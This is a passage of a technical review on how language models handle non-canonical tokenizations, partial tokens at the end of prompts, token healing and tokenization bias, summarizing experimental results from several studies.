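If models can read other segmentations, the canonical one need not be the best for every task. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks where they expected the usual tokens to get in the way. They used single characters for the first three and regrouped the digits for arithmetic:

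| Task | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Write words whose initials spell a given string | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choose the right description of some code | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |

If a model had internally converted every prompt to its canonical tokens, cutting the text differently could not have improved its results, because the model would have worked from the same tokens either way.

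In the counting task, the model had to count how many times a word's most common letter appeared. The canonical segmentation made each word a single token, so the model had to retrieve the spelling from its weights before counting. Splitting the word into single characters made that step unnecessary, but the model was still wrong about a quarter of the time, so retrieving the spelling was only part of the difficulty.

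Zheng and colleagues compared the same words cut in different ways, which tests segmentation more directly than two studies that seem to contradict this gain. Uzan and Pinter found that the number of tokens in a word had little to do with how well models counted its letters, and in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) models did better on words with fewer tokens. Both studies compared different words in their canonical segmentations, and words that the tokenizer splits into more pieces also tend to be rarer and longer.

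Splitting text into single characters does not help with every task about letters, because the model must still be able to follow the rest of the question. One of the 20 benchmarks, CUTE, asks models to manipulate letters, words and sentences, and Llama's score on it fell from 68.0 to 52.7 with single characters. Steger and colleagues' Llama model also got worse on letter puzzles, falling from 83.9 to 70.3, when they segmented the questions randomly.

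The task with initials used random five-letter strings such as "isman", and the model had to write one word for each letter. The tokenizer joins some of these letters into longer tokens. Splitting the string into single letters gives the model one token for each word.

The improvement on code is harder to explain. Each question paired a piece of code with four descriptions of what the code might do. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model more direct access to spelling. But understanding a program seems to depend less on spelling than counting letters does, and the gain on code was twice as large as the gain on counting letters. Cutting the code into characters also made the prompt much longer, so the model had more positions at which to compute. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the extra length alone would have helped.

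Arithmetic had the largest gain and has the best-understood cause. Llama 3.1's pre-tokenization pattern groups digits in threes from the left, while people group them from the right when they write commas. One of Zheng and colleagues' problems looks like this in each form:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849, 207, 991, 3 | 8, 492, 079, 913 |
| Second number | 487, 727, 848, 2 | 4, 877, 278, 482 |
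| Sum | 133, 693, 583, 95 | 13, 369, 358, 395 |

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, each group in the sum depends on the matching groups in the two numbers and any carry. For example, 913 + 482 = 1,395, so that group of the sum is 395 and 1 carries to the next group, where 079 + 278 + 1 = 358. When digits are grouped from the left, the sum's groups don't line up with those of the two numbers if the sum has one more digit than they do. The sum's second group then depends on the last digit of the first group and the first two digits of the second group in both numbers.

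Grouping digits from the right also gives each token a consistent place value, so the last group always counts units and the one before it thousands. *IGC* (2025) points out that when digits are grouped from the left, matching a digit's place value to its token requires knowing the length of the whole number.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, had already found this effect in older OpenAI models. They could not choose the tokens directly, so they added commas to group the digits from the right. On sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Commas change the text as well as the tokens, but other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well with GPT-3.5. Separators that grouped the digits from the left didn't help. Extra spaces didn't help either, so the longer prompt was not the cause.

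GPT-3.5's errors are consistent with shifted digit groups being the cause. With digits grouped from the left, its accuracy was 8.25% when the sum had more digits than either number. In almost all of these failures, it wrote the first three digits correctly but got the fourth digit, the first in the second token, wrong. When the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers, it did nearly as well with digits grouped from the left as from the right.

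In Singh and Strouse's main test, digits were grouped the same way in the answers as in the questions. Zheng and colleagues regrouped only the prompt, and since models usually write canonical tokens, Llama probably still grouped the digits in its answers from the left. If so, its improvement can't be explained by answers that align with the questions, and the fixed place value of each token is the more likely reason.

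GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When Singh and Strouse gave it examples that repeated each problem with commas before solving it, GPT-3.5 did almost as well as when they supplied the commas. It did not get the same benefit without rewriting the numbers.

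## Where tolerance of other segmentations comes from in training

Most of the benchmark results so far come from instruction-tuned models. After pretraining, developers use supervised fine-tuning to train these models on example answers to requests, then adjust them using preferences between answers or rewards for correct ones. Tolerance of unusual segmentations could come from pretraining, in which case models must learn it from canonical text. It could also come from the later stages, and may then have more to do with how developers train models to answer than with anything models encode about tokens.

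### Hidden states during pretraining

Jain and colleagues looked for signs of tolerance in OLMo-2-7B at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They used prompts from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, and gave each canonical token a 50% chance of being replaced by a random segmentation of the same text. They then compared the hidden states at the last position of the prompt. Let h⁰ be the hidden state in some layer after the canonical prompt, and hᵘ the hidden state in that layer after re-cut version u. The displacement is

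xᵘ = hᵘ − h⁰.

For S re-cut versions, and hidden states made up of D numbers each, they calculated

mean displacement = ‖ (1/S) Σᵤ xᵘ ‖

variance = Σᵢ Σᵤ (xᵢᵘ − x̄ᵢ)² / ((D − 1)S),

where xᵢᵘ is the i-th number in xᵘ and x̄ᵢ is its average over the S versions. The mean measures how far re-cutting shifts the hidden state in a common direction, and the variance measures how much the re-cut versions differ from one another. If the model were completely invariant to segmentation, both would be zero. If it only separated canonical prompts from all others, the variance would be zero but the mean would not.

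Both quantities fell substantially in most layers during pretraining, but neither reached zero. The mean grew only in the last layer, layer 32. In OLMo-2-7B, this "layer" is just layer 31 after a normalization step, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size and multiplies each number by a learned factor. The growth therefore doesn't come from further processing of the text. It can still affect what the model writes, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the rescaled state.

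The measure has two weaknesses. It doesn't correct for the overall size of the hidden states, so the displacement could shrink because the hidden states did. HumanEval prompts also end with the quotation marks that close the problem description. The model's main task at that point is to start writing code, so the hidden states there might be similar even if the model had processed the descriptions differently.

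Jain and colleagues also added typos to the same prompts, by doubling a letter or replacing it with its neighbour on the keyboard, and tokenized the result canonically. The mean displacement again settled down in every layer except the last. The model seems to become less sensitive to small disturbances of many kinds during pretraining. Learning the merge rules would not explain this, because typos change the text itself and the tokenizer had already applied its rules to the misspelled words.

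### Copying a re-cut passage

A second experiment by Jain and colleagues tests more directly whether the model understands text in a non-canonical segmentation. They showed OLMo-2-7B a Wikipedia passage in a random segmentation, told it that the next text was identical, and measured its surprisal on the same passage in canonical tokens. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Without the first copy, it averaged about 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8%. With the first copy in context, it fell to about 0.06 nats, or 94%.

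The benefit grew over pretraining. At later checkpoints, surprisal levelled off for passages without a first copy but kept falling for passages that followed a re-cut copy. Models therefore learn to use re-cut text before any instruction tuning. The final model also predicted the canonical tokens instead of repeating the fragments from the first copy. To do this, it had to link the fragments to canonical tokens, but it didn't need to encode the merge rules, because most of those tokens had appeared many times in ordinary training text. Each canonical token in the second copy was also further evidence of which segmentation would follow.

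The tolerance is still incomplete after training. In the conference abstract *Tokenization gauge symmetry in language modeling*, Jain, Day and Can measured how much worse several open models predict text in other segmentations. They report that the relative increase in error follows a simple law based on how much less compactly the new segmentation encodes the text. This gradual loss fits the MARS fellows' description of a partial symmetry.

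### Solving problems from re-cut prompts

To measure the effect on the model's answers, Jain and colleagues defined a score called pass@retok. For each problem, they made 30 random segmentations at each of five re-cutting rates and added the canonical one, which gave 151 versions of the prompt. The model always chose its most probable next token, so its answers could differ only because of the segmentation. If c of the n versions lead to a correct answer, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen versions does so is

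pass@retok(k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if 3 of 10 versions work, pass@retok(1) is 0.3 and pass@retok(2) is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The usual score, pass@k, uses the same formula, but the prompt stays canonical and the answers vary because the model samples its tokens at random.

The instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B did worse with re-cut prompts than with ordinary sampling on HumanEval, on school mathematics problems, and on the same mathematics problems rewritten as Python functions. The gap was largest on HumanEval. The model did better with re-cut prompts on some problems, and it solved a few HumanEval problems only from re-cut prompts. A high pass@retok at large k is therefore not a sign of invariance, because a fully invariant model would give the same answer to every version of a prompt, and trying more versions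 would never help.

Typos did less harm than re-cutting on HumanEval. Jain and colleagues suggest that changing the text leads the model to try a wider range of solutions, making it likelier that one works. But prompts with typos also scored higher at k = 1, where variety can't help because there is only one attempt. A simpler explanation is that the re-cut prompts were harder to read, since a typo altered one letter of a token while re-cutting could break the token into many pieces.

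Jain and colleagues tracked pass@retok across training on only one benchmark, HumanEval. It rose gradually during pretraining, jumped after supervised fine-tuning, rose again with preference training and changed little in the final reinforcement learning stage. They conclude that segmentation invariance comes mainly from post-training. However, pass@k with canonical prompts rose at the same stages, so much of the improvement may be that the model became better at programming. The gap between the two scores would have to shrink relative to the model's general ability to show that invariance itself increased. Ability and tolerance can also differ between model families. Qwen3-8B did almost as well on HumanEval with re-cut prompts as with canonical ones, but the gap was much larger for Gemma and Pythia models.

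### What instruction tuning adds

Zheng and colleagues found a much sharper difference between base and instruction-tuned models in the text the models wrote. They gave OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 models everyday requests split into single characters. One score was the share of words in the answer that are among the 10,000 most common English words. Another was 1 minus the number of grammatical mistakes per word. For the base models, neither score exceeded 0.32. When someone who likes to host guests asked for a recipe, one base model began "I aam glade tio hear" and went on, in the same garbled spelling, about having guests at home, so it had evidently understood part of the request.

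Instruction-tuned versions of the same models wrote far more normal text, and most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-1B on instructions and responses, then repeated the fine-tuning, changing one thing at a time. The model trained with the standard procedure had a spelling score of 0.786 on character-level prompts.

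Developers usually train the model to predict only the response, but training it to predict the instruction as well did not remove the effect. Replacing the chat template (the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) with the words "Question" and "Answer" did not remove it either. The score fell to 0.0698 when the researchers removed the template and joined each instruction directly to its response. It was only 0.181 when they kept the template but split a single response across the two turns, so that the second turn continued the first.

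The model therefore needs to learn that a new turn has begun and that it should answer the previous turn, not continue it. Markers in the prompt are not enough by themselves, because the base models also received requests in a question-and-answer format. This training includes no non-canonical segmentations and gives the model no new information about merges. The model learns to write normal text after a marker, whatever came before.

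### Unusual cuts as misspellings

Zheng and colleagues propose that base and instruction-tuned models both recover the meaning of re-segmented words but treat them as misspellings. A base model predicts how a document continues, and a document full of spelling mistakes usually continues with more of them. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer badly spelled requests in good English.

They tested this explanation on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the first test, the model had to repeat a word given in a non-canonical segmentation, correcting any typos. In the second, it saw a real misspelling in canonical tokens next to the correctly spelled word in non-canonical tokens, and had to say which was misspelled. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

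| Model | Repeat the word | Find the misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 90.8 | 48.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 92.0 | 55.8 |

The first result is good evidence that base models can recognize re-cut words. The second is harder to interpret, because a model would score about 50%, the same as guessing, if it classified both words as misspelled, classified neither as misspelled, or was bad at this kind of question. A useful control would pair each real misspelling with the correct word in its canonical tokens. If the model did well on those pairs and failed only when the correct word was re-cut, the segmentation would have to be the cause.

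Other evidence gives the explanation some support. The garbled answers look like imitations of bad spelling, and Jain and colleagues found that typos and alternative segmentations shifted hidden states in similar ways as training progressed. But Kaplan and colleagues recovered the intended word from Llama 2's hidden states about twice as often for split words as for misspelled ones, so models do not process the two identically.

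If the explanation is right, these models can't easily report whether a word is misspelled or just unusually segmented. They might still encode which token sequences are canonical, because the test requires a verbal answer and a model may not be able to report everything it encodes. But a model that could process any segmentation by applying the merge rules, and could use the result when answering, should pass this test, because it would convert the re-cut word into its canonical tokens and find no error.

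### Do the studies disagree?

Zheng and colleagues say that robustness arises during supervised fine-tuning, while Jain and colleagues describe a symmetry that emerges gradually over pretraining. They disagree less than it seems, because the studies mostly measured different abilities. The hidden states and the copying experiment show how well a base model reads re-cut text, while the spelling scores show whether it can write normally afterward. Zheng and colleagues' own word-repetition test supports Jain and colleagues' finding that base models can already read re-cut text.

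Steger and colleagues provide further evidence for this distinction. In one experiment, they gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B ten solved examples before each question. Random segmentation lowered its accuracy from 78.1% to 71.3% on school science questions, and from 92.0% to 84.6% on questions about cause and effect. The model only had to assign probabilities to answers in canonical tokens, not write anything. A model can therefore understand most of a randomly segmented question without instruction tuning.

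The two studies still differ on writing. Jain and colleagues' base model wrote some correct programs from its set of prompts, whereas Zheng and colleagues' base models wrote mostly nonsense. Splitting every word into single characters is a much harsher change than most of the re-cuts in pass@retok, whose 151 versions include the canonical prompt. Running both kinds of prompt through the same base model, with the same amount of re-cutting, would show whether programming is an exception.

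### Training on several segmentations

The models discussed so far learned their tolerance from text that was almost entirely in its canonical segmentation. Developers can also train for tolerance directly by showing a model the same text in different segmentations.

Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, trained machine translation models while randomly skipping BPE merges, usually with a probability of 0.1 per merge. They used standard BPE when translating new text. Translation improved by about 0.5 to 2.4 BLEU points in all twelve language directions they tested, and the largest gains were mostly on small datasets.

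Skipping merges on both sides of the translation helped with small datasets but hurt with large ones. With 16 million English–French sentence pairs, standard BPE scored 34.37. Varying the segmentation of only the source text, the model's input, raised this to 34.82, while also varying that of the target text, which the model is trained to produce, lowered it to 33.66.

Provilkov and colleagues also found that models trained with very high skipping rates could not translate standard BPE input. These models had trained on text split almost into single characters and had rarely seen the longer tokens. Training on one kind of segmentation does not automatically teach a model to read every other kind, because the model needs enough experience with the tokens involved.

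*StochasTok* applied random splitting to language models, usually with about one split for every ten tokens. The researchers pretrained a 50-million-parameter model this way, then prompted it with "The chef sighed and put the" in six segmentations. For five of them it continued with "dish on the table". After the most heavily split prompt it wrote "moustache" in three pieces, so it had learned to write unusual segmentations as well as read them. A model trained only on canonical segmentations gave a different continuation for almost every version of the prompt, and some made no sense.

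The two models also differed clearly in their hidden states. The researchers measured the distance between the hidden states for different segmentations of a word, relative to the typical distance between different words. The segmentations moved closer together from layer to layer in the model trained with random splits, but not in the model trained on canonical text. This seems to conflict with the studies of Llama 2, which was trained on canonical text and still reassembles many split words in its layers. Model size and the amount of training may explain the difference, since Llama 2 is over a hundred times larger.

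Steger and colleagues also found very little tolerance in a 50-million-parameter model pretrained on canonical text. They compared it with a model that had trained on about one random split for every two tokens. Each cell gives the accuracy with canonical text and then with randomly split text:

| Test | Score from guessing | Canonical training | Training with random splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 25 | 37.8 / 27.2 | 33.0 / 31.2 |
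| Grammar | 50 | 84.8 / 69.0 | 83.0 / 80.4 |
| Cause and effect | 50 | 66.0 / 49.0 | 61.0 / 59.0 |
| Continuing a text | 25 | 31.6 / 27.4 | 29.6 / 30.6 |

Random splitting reduced the canonically trained model's accuracy almost to chance on three of the four tests. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B lost much less accuracy on similar tests, even though its questions were segmented more finely. So a model can learn to read other segmentations from canonical text, but a small model with limited training learns little of this ability.

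Training with random splits raised perplexity on canonical text from 29.77 to 53.06. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because the model has to divide its probability between the whole next word and its split versions. The model became more tolerant of other segmentations but assigned less probability to the canonical one, which is further reason not to treat tolerance as a sign that a model encodes the merge rules. *StochasTok* found no drop in performance on standard benchmarks, but it used far fewer splits.

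### Varying segmentations only in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on varied segmentations can avoid this cost if the answers stay canonical. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-1B on letter puzzles, such as finding the word that contains the most b's, and tested it on similar puzzles in random segmentations. They used the *StochasTok* method and one of their own, Uniform-K, which chooses at random among all segmentations with a given number of splits:

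| Fine-tuning data | Splits per token | Accuracy with canonical text (%) | Change with random segmentation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8 | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2 | −0.6 |

Uniform-K can produce segmentations that StochasTok can't. StochasTok makes one split at a time, and both halves must be in the vocabulary. It can't split "revolution" into re|vol|ution because neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token. StochasTok also keeps every boundary in the canonical segmentation, while Uniform-K can move them.

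The difference matters more when someone deliberately looks for a bad segmentation. Steger and colleagues searched for one by making small changes to the cuts and keeping whichever change most favoured a wrong answer. The accuracy of the canonically fine-tuned model fell from 94% to 6.1%. With Uniform-K fine-tuning, it fell only to 69.6%. In another comparison, training on more segmentations improved resistance to stronger searches, but choosing more evenly among the same segmentations made no significant difference. Even the better models depended on the segmentation, although this was hardly visible in their average scores.

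A model can also adapt without changes to its weights. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.3% on randomly segmented letter puzzles when the ten solved examples in its prompt were segmented canonically, and 81.7% when Steger and colleagues segmented the examples randomly too. Its accuracy on canonical puzzles rose by only about one point. Gains on the other tests were smaller, roughly one to five points. Some of the accuracy lost to unusual segmentation may therefore come from the sudden switch between familiar and unfamiliar tokens.

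Fine-tuning did much less to close the gap in Ghosh and Jyothi's experiment. They took a model whose scores match those of Qwen3-8B and trained a small set of added weights on 1,116 English science questions. Some versions of the training data repeated each question in up to 30 copies. The copies were either all canonical or a mixture of canonical, single-character and other segmentations chosen to cover a range of lengths. The table gives average accuracy across languages:

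| Fine-tuning data | Canonical | Random | Characters | Relative loss with random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 8.5 |
| One canonical copy | 79.2 | 72.3 | 66.3 | 9.0 |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 9.4 |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 8.6 |

Training on copies of each question segmented in different ways seems to help mostly by giving the model more practice with the questions. Thirty identical copies with the canonical segmentation produced almost two-thirds of the gain on random segmentations. The varied copies raised accuracy by three points on randomly segmented questions and by 3.5 points on canonical ones, so the relative loss hardly changed. Ghosh and Jyothi nevertheless describe the varied copies as an effective remedy for sensitivity to segmentation. They also attribute the improvement from one canonical copy to ten to seeing several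 tokenizations of the same question, but those ten copies all had the same tokenization.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the gap nearly closed in one and not in the other. Steger and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of puzzle in English, with 10,000 training questions in ten random segmentations each. Ghosh and Jyothi trained on far fewer questions, all in English, and tested in many languages. Their training could teach the model that English fragments spell familiar words but gave it no practice with fragments of Hungarian or Basque.

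## What happens when a prompt stops in the middle of a token

In the experiments so far, researchers gave models text in unusual segmentations. A prompt in its canonical segmentation can also cause trouble if it stops where the tokenizer would not have split the finished text. To continue as a person would, the model then has to write a token that never followed the last one in training. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the partial token problem. How strongly models avoid such tokens shows how well they have learned which pairs the tokenizer never produces.

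### A language with two letters

Take a language with two letters, a and b, in which each letter is equally likely to be either one, whatever came before. The tokenizer has a single merge rule, (a,b), so the vocabulary is a, b and ab. The encoder joins every a to a b that comes straight after it, so the token a appears only when the next letter is another a. A model that had learned this data perfectly would predict the next token with these probabilities:

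| Previous token | a | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| b, ab, or none (start of text) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If a user types the letter "a", the next letter should be "b" half the time. But the model receives the prompt as the token "a", and a perfect model then gives "b" a probability of zero and always continues with another "a".

This prediction is correct for the model's training data, where the token "a" showed both that the letter was an a and that the tokenizer had not joined it to the next letter, but the user meant only the letter.

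Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024) work through a similar example in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* and point out that more training data cannot solve the problem, because even a perfect model fails this way. They trained a small GPT-2-style model with a vocabulary of eight tokens on random text made up of two letters. When they prompted it in the usual way, its next-letter probabilities were far from the true ones, and some were close to zero.

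### Web addresses and unfinished words

Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023), in *The Art of Prompt Design*, found the problem in StableLM, an open model with three billion parameters. They gave it the beginning of a web link, ending in "http:". The model put a space before the two slashes, which broke the link. When they left out the colon, the model completed the link correctly. StableLM's tokenizer has a single token for "://", so in training the model almost never saw a separate colon followed by two slashes. The notebook version also includes five random completions of each prompt. Four were broken with the colon and none without it, so the model usually avoids putting two slashes right after a separate colon, but not always.

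About 70% of StableLM's 10,000 most common tokens are the beginning of some longer token, but this is only a rough guide to how many prompts are at risk. In GPT-2's vocabulary, T is the beginning of Th, yet a prompt that ends in T can still continue to "Thing", because T|hing is the canonical split. A prompt that ends in Th can't continue to "Thing", because the tokenizer never puts ing after Th. This happens even though the tokenizer doesn't use a single token for the whole word.

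A single space can have the same effect. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-2 with "In the kingdom of the blind, the". GPT-2 gave "one" (with its leading space) a probability of 0.98 and completed the proverb about the one-eyed man. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and GPT-2 wrote about the ills of the world instead.

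### How large the effect is

Most English prompts avoid this problem because tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so a finished word ends at a token boundary. *SuperBPE* (2025) points out that chat models avoid it at the end of the user's message, where a special token separates the message from the answer.

Xu and colleagues looked for text in which a prompt can end with a complete word and still stop inside a token. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In German, with its long compound words, the range was 3% to 38%. In code, six of the seven tokenizers joined more than half of the punctuation marks to whatever came next.

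To measure the effect on models, they showed each model a text, asked it to repeat the text, and supplied the beginning of the repetition. This beginning stopped either at a word or punctuation boundary inside a token, or at the last token boundary before it. The last column of the table converts the average change in log-probability into a factor:

| Text | Model | Correct when cut at a token boundary (%) | Correct when cut inside a token (%) | Fall in probability of the right token |
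|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen3-32B | 93.9 | 15.4 | 1,800-fold |
| German | Qwen3-32B | 89.5 | 16.4 | 740-fold |
| German | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.4 | 27.1 | 65-fold |
| German | OLMo-2-7B | 85.2 | 22.4 | 38-fold |
| Code | Qwen3-32B | 88.5 | 5.1 | 1,900-fold |
| Code | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2 | 5.2 | 930-fold |
| Code | Gemma-3-4B | 99.6 | 4.0 | 10-fold |

The paper's abstract describes a fall of three orders of magnitude, which fits Qwen's results in Chinese and code but is too large for several other models. Even Gemma's tenfold fall made another continuation more likely almost every time.

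Xu and colleagues also found the problem when they asked models to translate sentences or write code from a description, which gave them nothing to copy. This matters because a model could fail the repetition task for a reason unrelated to forbidden pairs. If it repeats text by finding its latest token in the original and writing whatever came next, it loses its place when the prompt ends inside a token, because the original doesn't contain the prompt's last token at that point. For Qwen3-32B, the probability of the right token fell even further in the translation and coding tasks than in the repetition task, by a factor of about 15,000 in Chinese.

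The errors also suggest that Qwen was still following the sentence, because in two cases it avoided the forbidden token but kept roughly the right meaning. One prompt ended in 是 ("is"), and the next word was 一个 ("a"), which the tokenizer joins to 是. Qwen skipped 一个 and went straight to the noun. After 出现 ("appear"), it replaced 在 ("in") with 于, a different token that means much the same.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and some did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer splits text. The two-letter language gives reason to expect the same result, because a perfect model of that language fails completely.

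### What a model has to know

These results are good evidence that models learn which tokens cannot follow which. However, a model can learn this without learning any merge rules or even any spellings. Suppose we call the tokens in the two-letter language 1, 2 and 3 instead of a, b and ab. The training data would be the same, because the model only receives numbers. It would learn that 2 never follows 1, but it would not need to learn that 3 spells 1 and 2 joined together.

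This knowledge is enough to write canonically, as the pair theorem implies, but the experiments don't test whether a model can work out where a new string is split into tokens. They mostly involve common combinations, such as a bracket followed by a colon, where the missing pair is easy to learn.

Hayase and colleagues measured how much probability two OLMo 2 models assign to tokens that the tokenizer forbids in ordinary text. Ruling these tokens out reduced the models' prediction error by less than 0.03%. This is weak evidence about rare pairs, because most forbidden tokens would be unlikely to come next even if the tokenizer allowed them.

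A better test would be to have a model join two rare fragments into an invented word. Researchers could use only pairs missing from the training data, some because the tokenizer forbids them and others by chance. If the model gave the forbidden pairs less probability than equally rare permitted ones, it would have learned something more general than a list of missing pairs.

### Predicting from the text instead of the tokens

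A program can recover the right continuation without retraining the model. The method of Vieira and colleagues conditions on the prompt's text, whatever tokens the finished text might use. For a prompt s, it considers every token sequence whose text begins with s, ending each sequence as soon as it covers the whole prompt. These sequences make up the covering of s, written C(s). If p(v) is the probability that the model's output begins with the token sequence v, the probability that a text begins with s is

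P(s) = Σ p(v), summed over all v in C(s),

and the probability that the next character is c is

P(c | s) = P(sc) / P(s),

where sc is the prompt with c added.

In the two-letter language, the covering of the prompt "a" contains the tokens a and ab. Each has a probability of 1/4 at the start of a text, so P(a) = 1/2. The covering of "ab" contains the single token ab, with a probability of 1/4, and the sequence a|b, with a probability of zero. The chance of a b after "a" is therefore (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2, which is correct. The model's own predictions are enough to calculate this, but the usual way of prompting conditions on the token a rather than on the text "a".

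A real model's covering can be very large. GPT-2's covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 sequences, although the one that ends in the token for "world" has 98% of the total probability. Vieira and colleagues save time by keeping only the most probable sequences. Hayase and colleagues instead discard the non-canonical ones, which they identify by checking adjacent pairs of tokens. This leaves a single sequence for most of the prompt and a few branches at the end. On 100-character extracts, their method needed on average 0.72 more tokens of computation than ordinary prompting, compared with about 2 × 10³⁰ for the full covering.

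### Token healing

A simpler remedy is token healing, which Lundberg and Ribeiro describe. The program removes the last token of the prompt and requires the model's next token to begin with the removed text. For the web link, it removes the colon, and the model can then generate "://". Token healing also corrects a less visible bias in prompts that end in "http". Because "https" has its own token, the model predicts that the letter after a separate "http" token is probably not an s. With token healing, four of ten random completions began with "https".

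Backing up by one token is sometimes not enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" so that the last two tokens are ␣wor and l. Token healing removes the l, but the most likely token that begins with l is l itself, so the model ends up with the same tokens. Token healing also can't produce T|hing, the canonical segmentation of "Thing", when the prompt ends in Th, because it requires a token that begins with Th. The full correction can find this segmentation because the covering of "Th" includes it.

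*Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* extends token healing by backing up several tokens. Hayase and colleagues compared these methods on documents that they cut at random characters, using OLMo-2-1B for English and Qwen3-1.7B for Chinese. The table gives the percentage of next characters that each method predicted correctly:

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
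| Ordinary prompting | 29.5 | 32.8 |
| Token healing (one token) | 71.6 | 49.2 |
| Backing up two tokens | 76.3 | 49.6 |
| Backing up four tokens | 75.4 | 49.0 |
| Correction with canonical coverings | 81.6 | 52.7 |

Backing up four tokens was slightly worse than backing up two. Hayase and colleagues suggest that the model often regenerates the removed text in a non-canonical segmentation, which makes its next prediction worse.

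In Xu and colleagues' repetition task, the same correction raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 100% in Chinese, German and code. Token healing reached 99.1% in Chinese and 94.1% in code but only 83.2% in German. Cuts like the one in "Thing" may partly explain the lower German score. For example, the tokenizer splits Eigelb (egg yolk) into ␣E|igel|b, although the word consists of Ei (egg) and gelb (yellow).

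The correction also helps with programming, where people often ask for a completion in the middle of a name. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) reports an 18% improvement from a similar method on tasks in which the model fills a gap in existing code.

### Splitting tokens in training

Developers can make forbidden pairs less absolute by splitting some tokens at random in the training data. Suppose that in the two-letter language the tokenizer leaves a share q of the ab's as a|b. A perfect model would then predict b after the token a with probability

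P(b | a) = q / (1 + q).

If the tokenizer splits one ab in ten, this is about 9%. It reaches the true value of 50% only when the tokenizer splits every ab, so the merge rule has no effect. Random splitting can therefore reduce the problem but not remove it, as Lundberg and Ribeiro also note.

DeepSeek's developers randomly split some punctuation tokens when they trained DeepSeek-V3 to address this problem. Xu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek did not publish a comparison with and without the splits, so outsiders don't know how much they help. They recommend correcting the problem when the model is in use, because random splits make the encoding longer and spread a string's probability over several segmentations. The splits also put some non-canonical pairs in DeepSeek-V3's training data, so a test of whether the model has learned which pairs are forbidden would have to exclude those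 pairs.

### The effect of having a token of one's own

The choice of tokens also affects predictions when no prompt stops inside a token. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how much more probable a string such as "hello" becomes because the vocabulary has a single token for it. Comparing strings that have a token with strings that don't would be misleading, because BPE gives tokens to the more common strings. Training a second model without the token would answer a slightly different question and take too much compute to repeat for many tokens.

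Lesci and colleagues used the fact that BPE creates tokens in order and developers stop it after a fairly arbitrary number of them, such as 32,000. The strings just before and just after this cutoff are about equally common, but only those before it get their own tokens. The researchers ran BPE past the cutoff to find out which strings would have become tokens next, then trained models with the normal vocabulary. They averaged the log-probability each model gave each string across held-out text, fitted a line to the results for about 5,000 strings around the cutoff, and measured the jump there. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

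In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings with their own token and an estimated −10.60 without one. Having a token therefore made a string about 17 times as probable, a difference of 2.88 nats. In models with 340 and 850 million parameters, the effect was around 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. In the small model, the effect fell sharply early in training and then slowly grew again.

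This result doesn't involve forbidden pairs, because all the segmentations in the comparison are canonical. A perfect model would never write a forbidden token, and Lesci and colleagues prove that it would give a string the same probability whether or not the string had its own token. Better learning should therefore strengthen a model's avoidance of forbidden tokens but shrink the jump at the cutoff. The jump is a sign of imperfect learning and evidence against full segmentation invariance, even in ordinary text. All of these models are far smaller than Qwen3-32B, and the method measures the effect only for the fairly rare strings near the cutoff, so the effect in large models could be quite different.

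## How closely models keep to canonical segmentation when they write

A prompt that stops in the middle of a token pushes a model towards tokens that the tokenizer would never produce there, and models mostly avoid them. A model writing freely doesn't face this pressure, but it still occasionally produces a non-canonical segmentation because no token has zero probability. How often and where this happens helps to show whether models have learned a rule or only many separate habits.

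### The canonicality rate

Vieira and colleagues define a model's canonicality rate as the probability that a text it writes is canonical from beginning to end. If Y is a token sequence sampled from the model p, and D is the set of canonical sequences, the rate is

Z = Pr[Y ∈ D].

Anyone who throws away the non-canonical samples and keeps the rest is sampling from a new distribution:

g(v) = p(v) / Z if v is canonical, and 0 otherwise.

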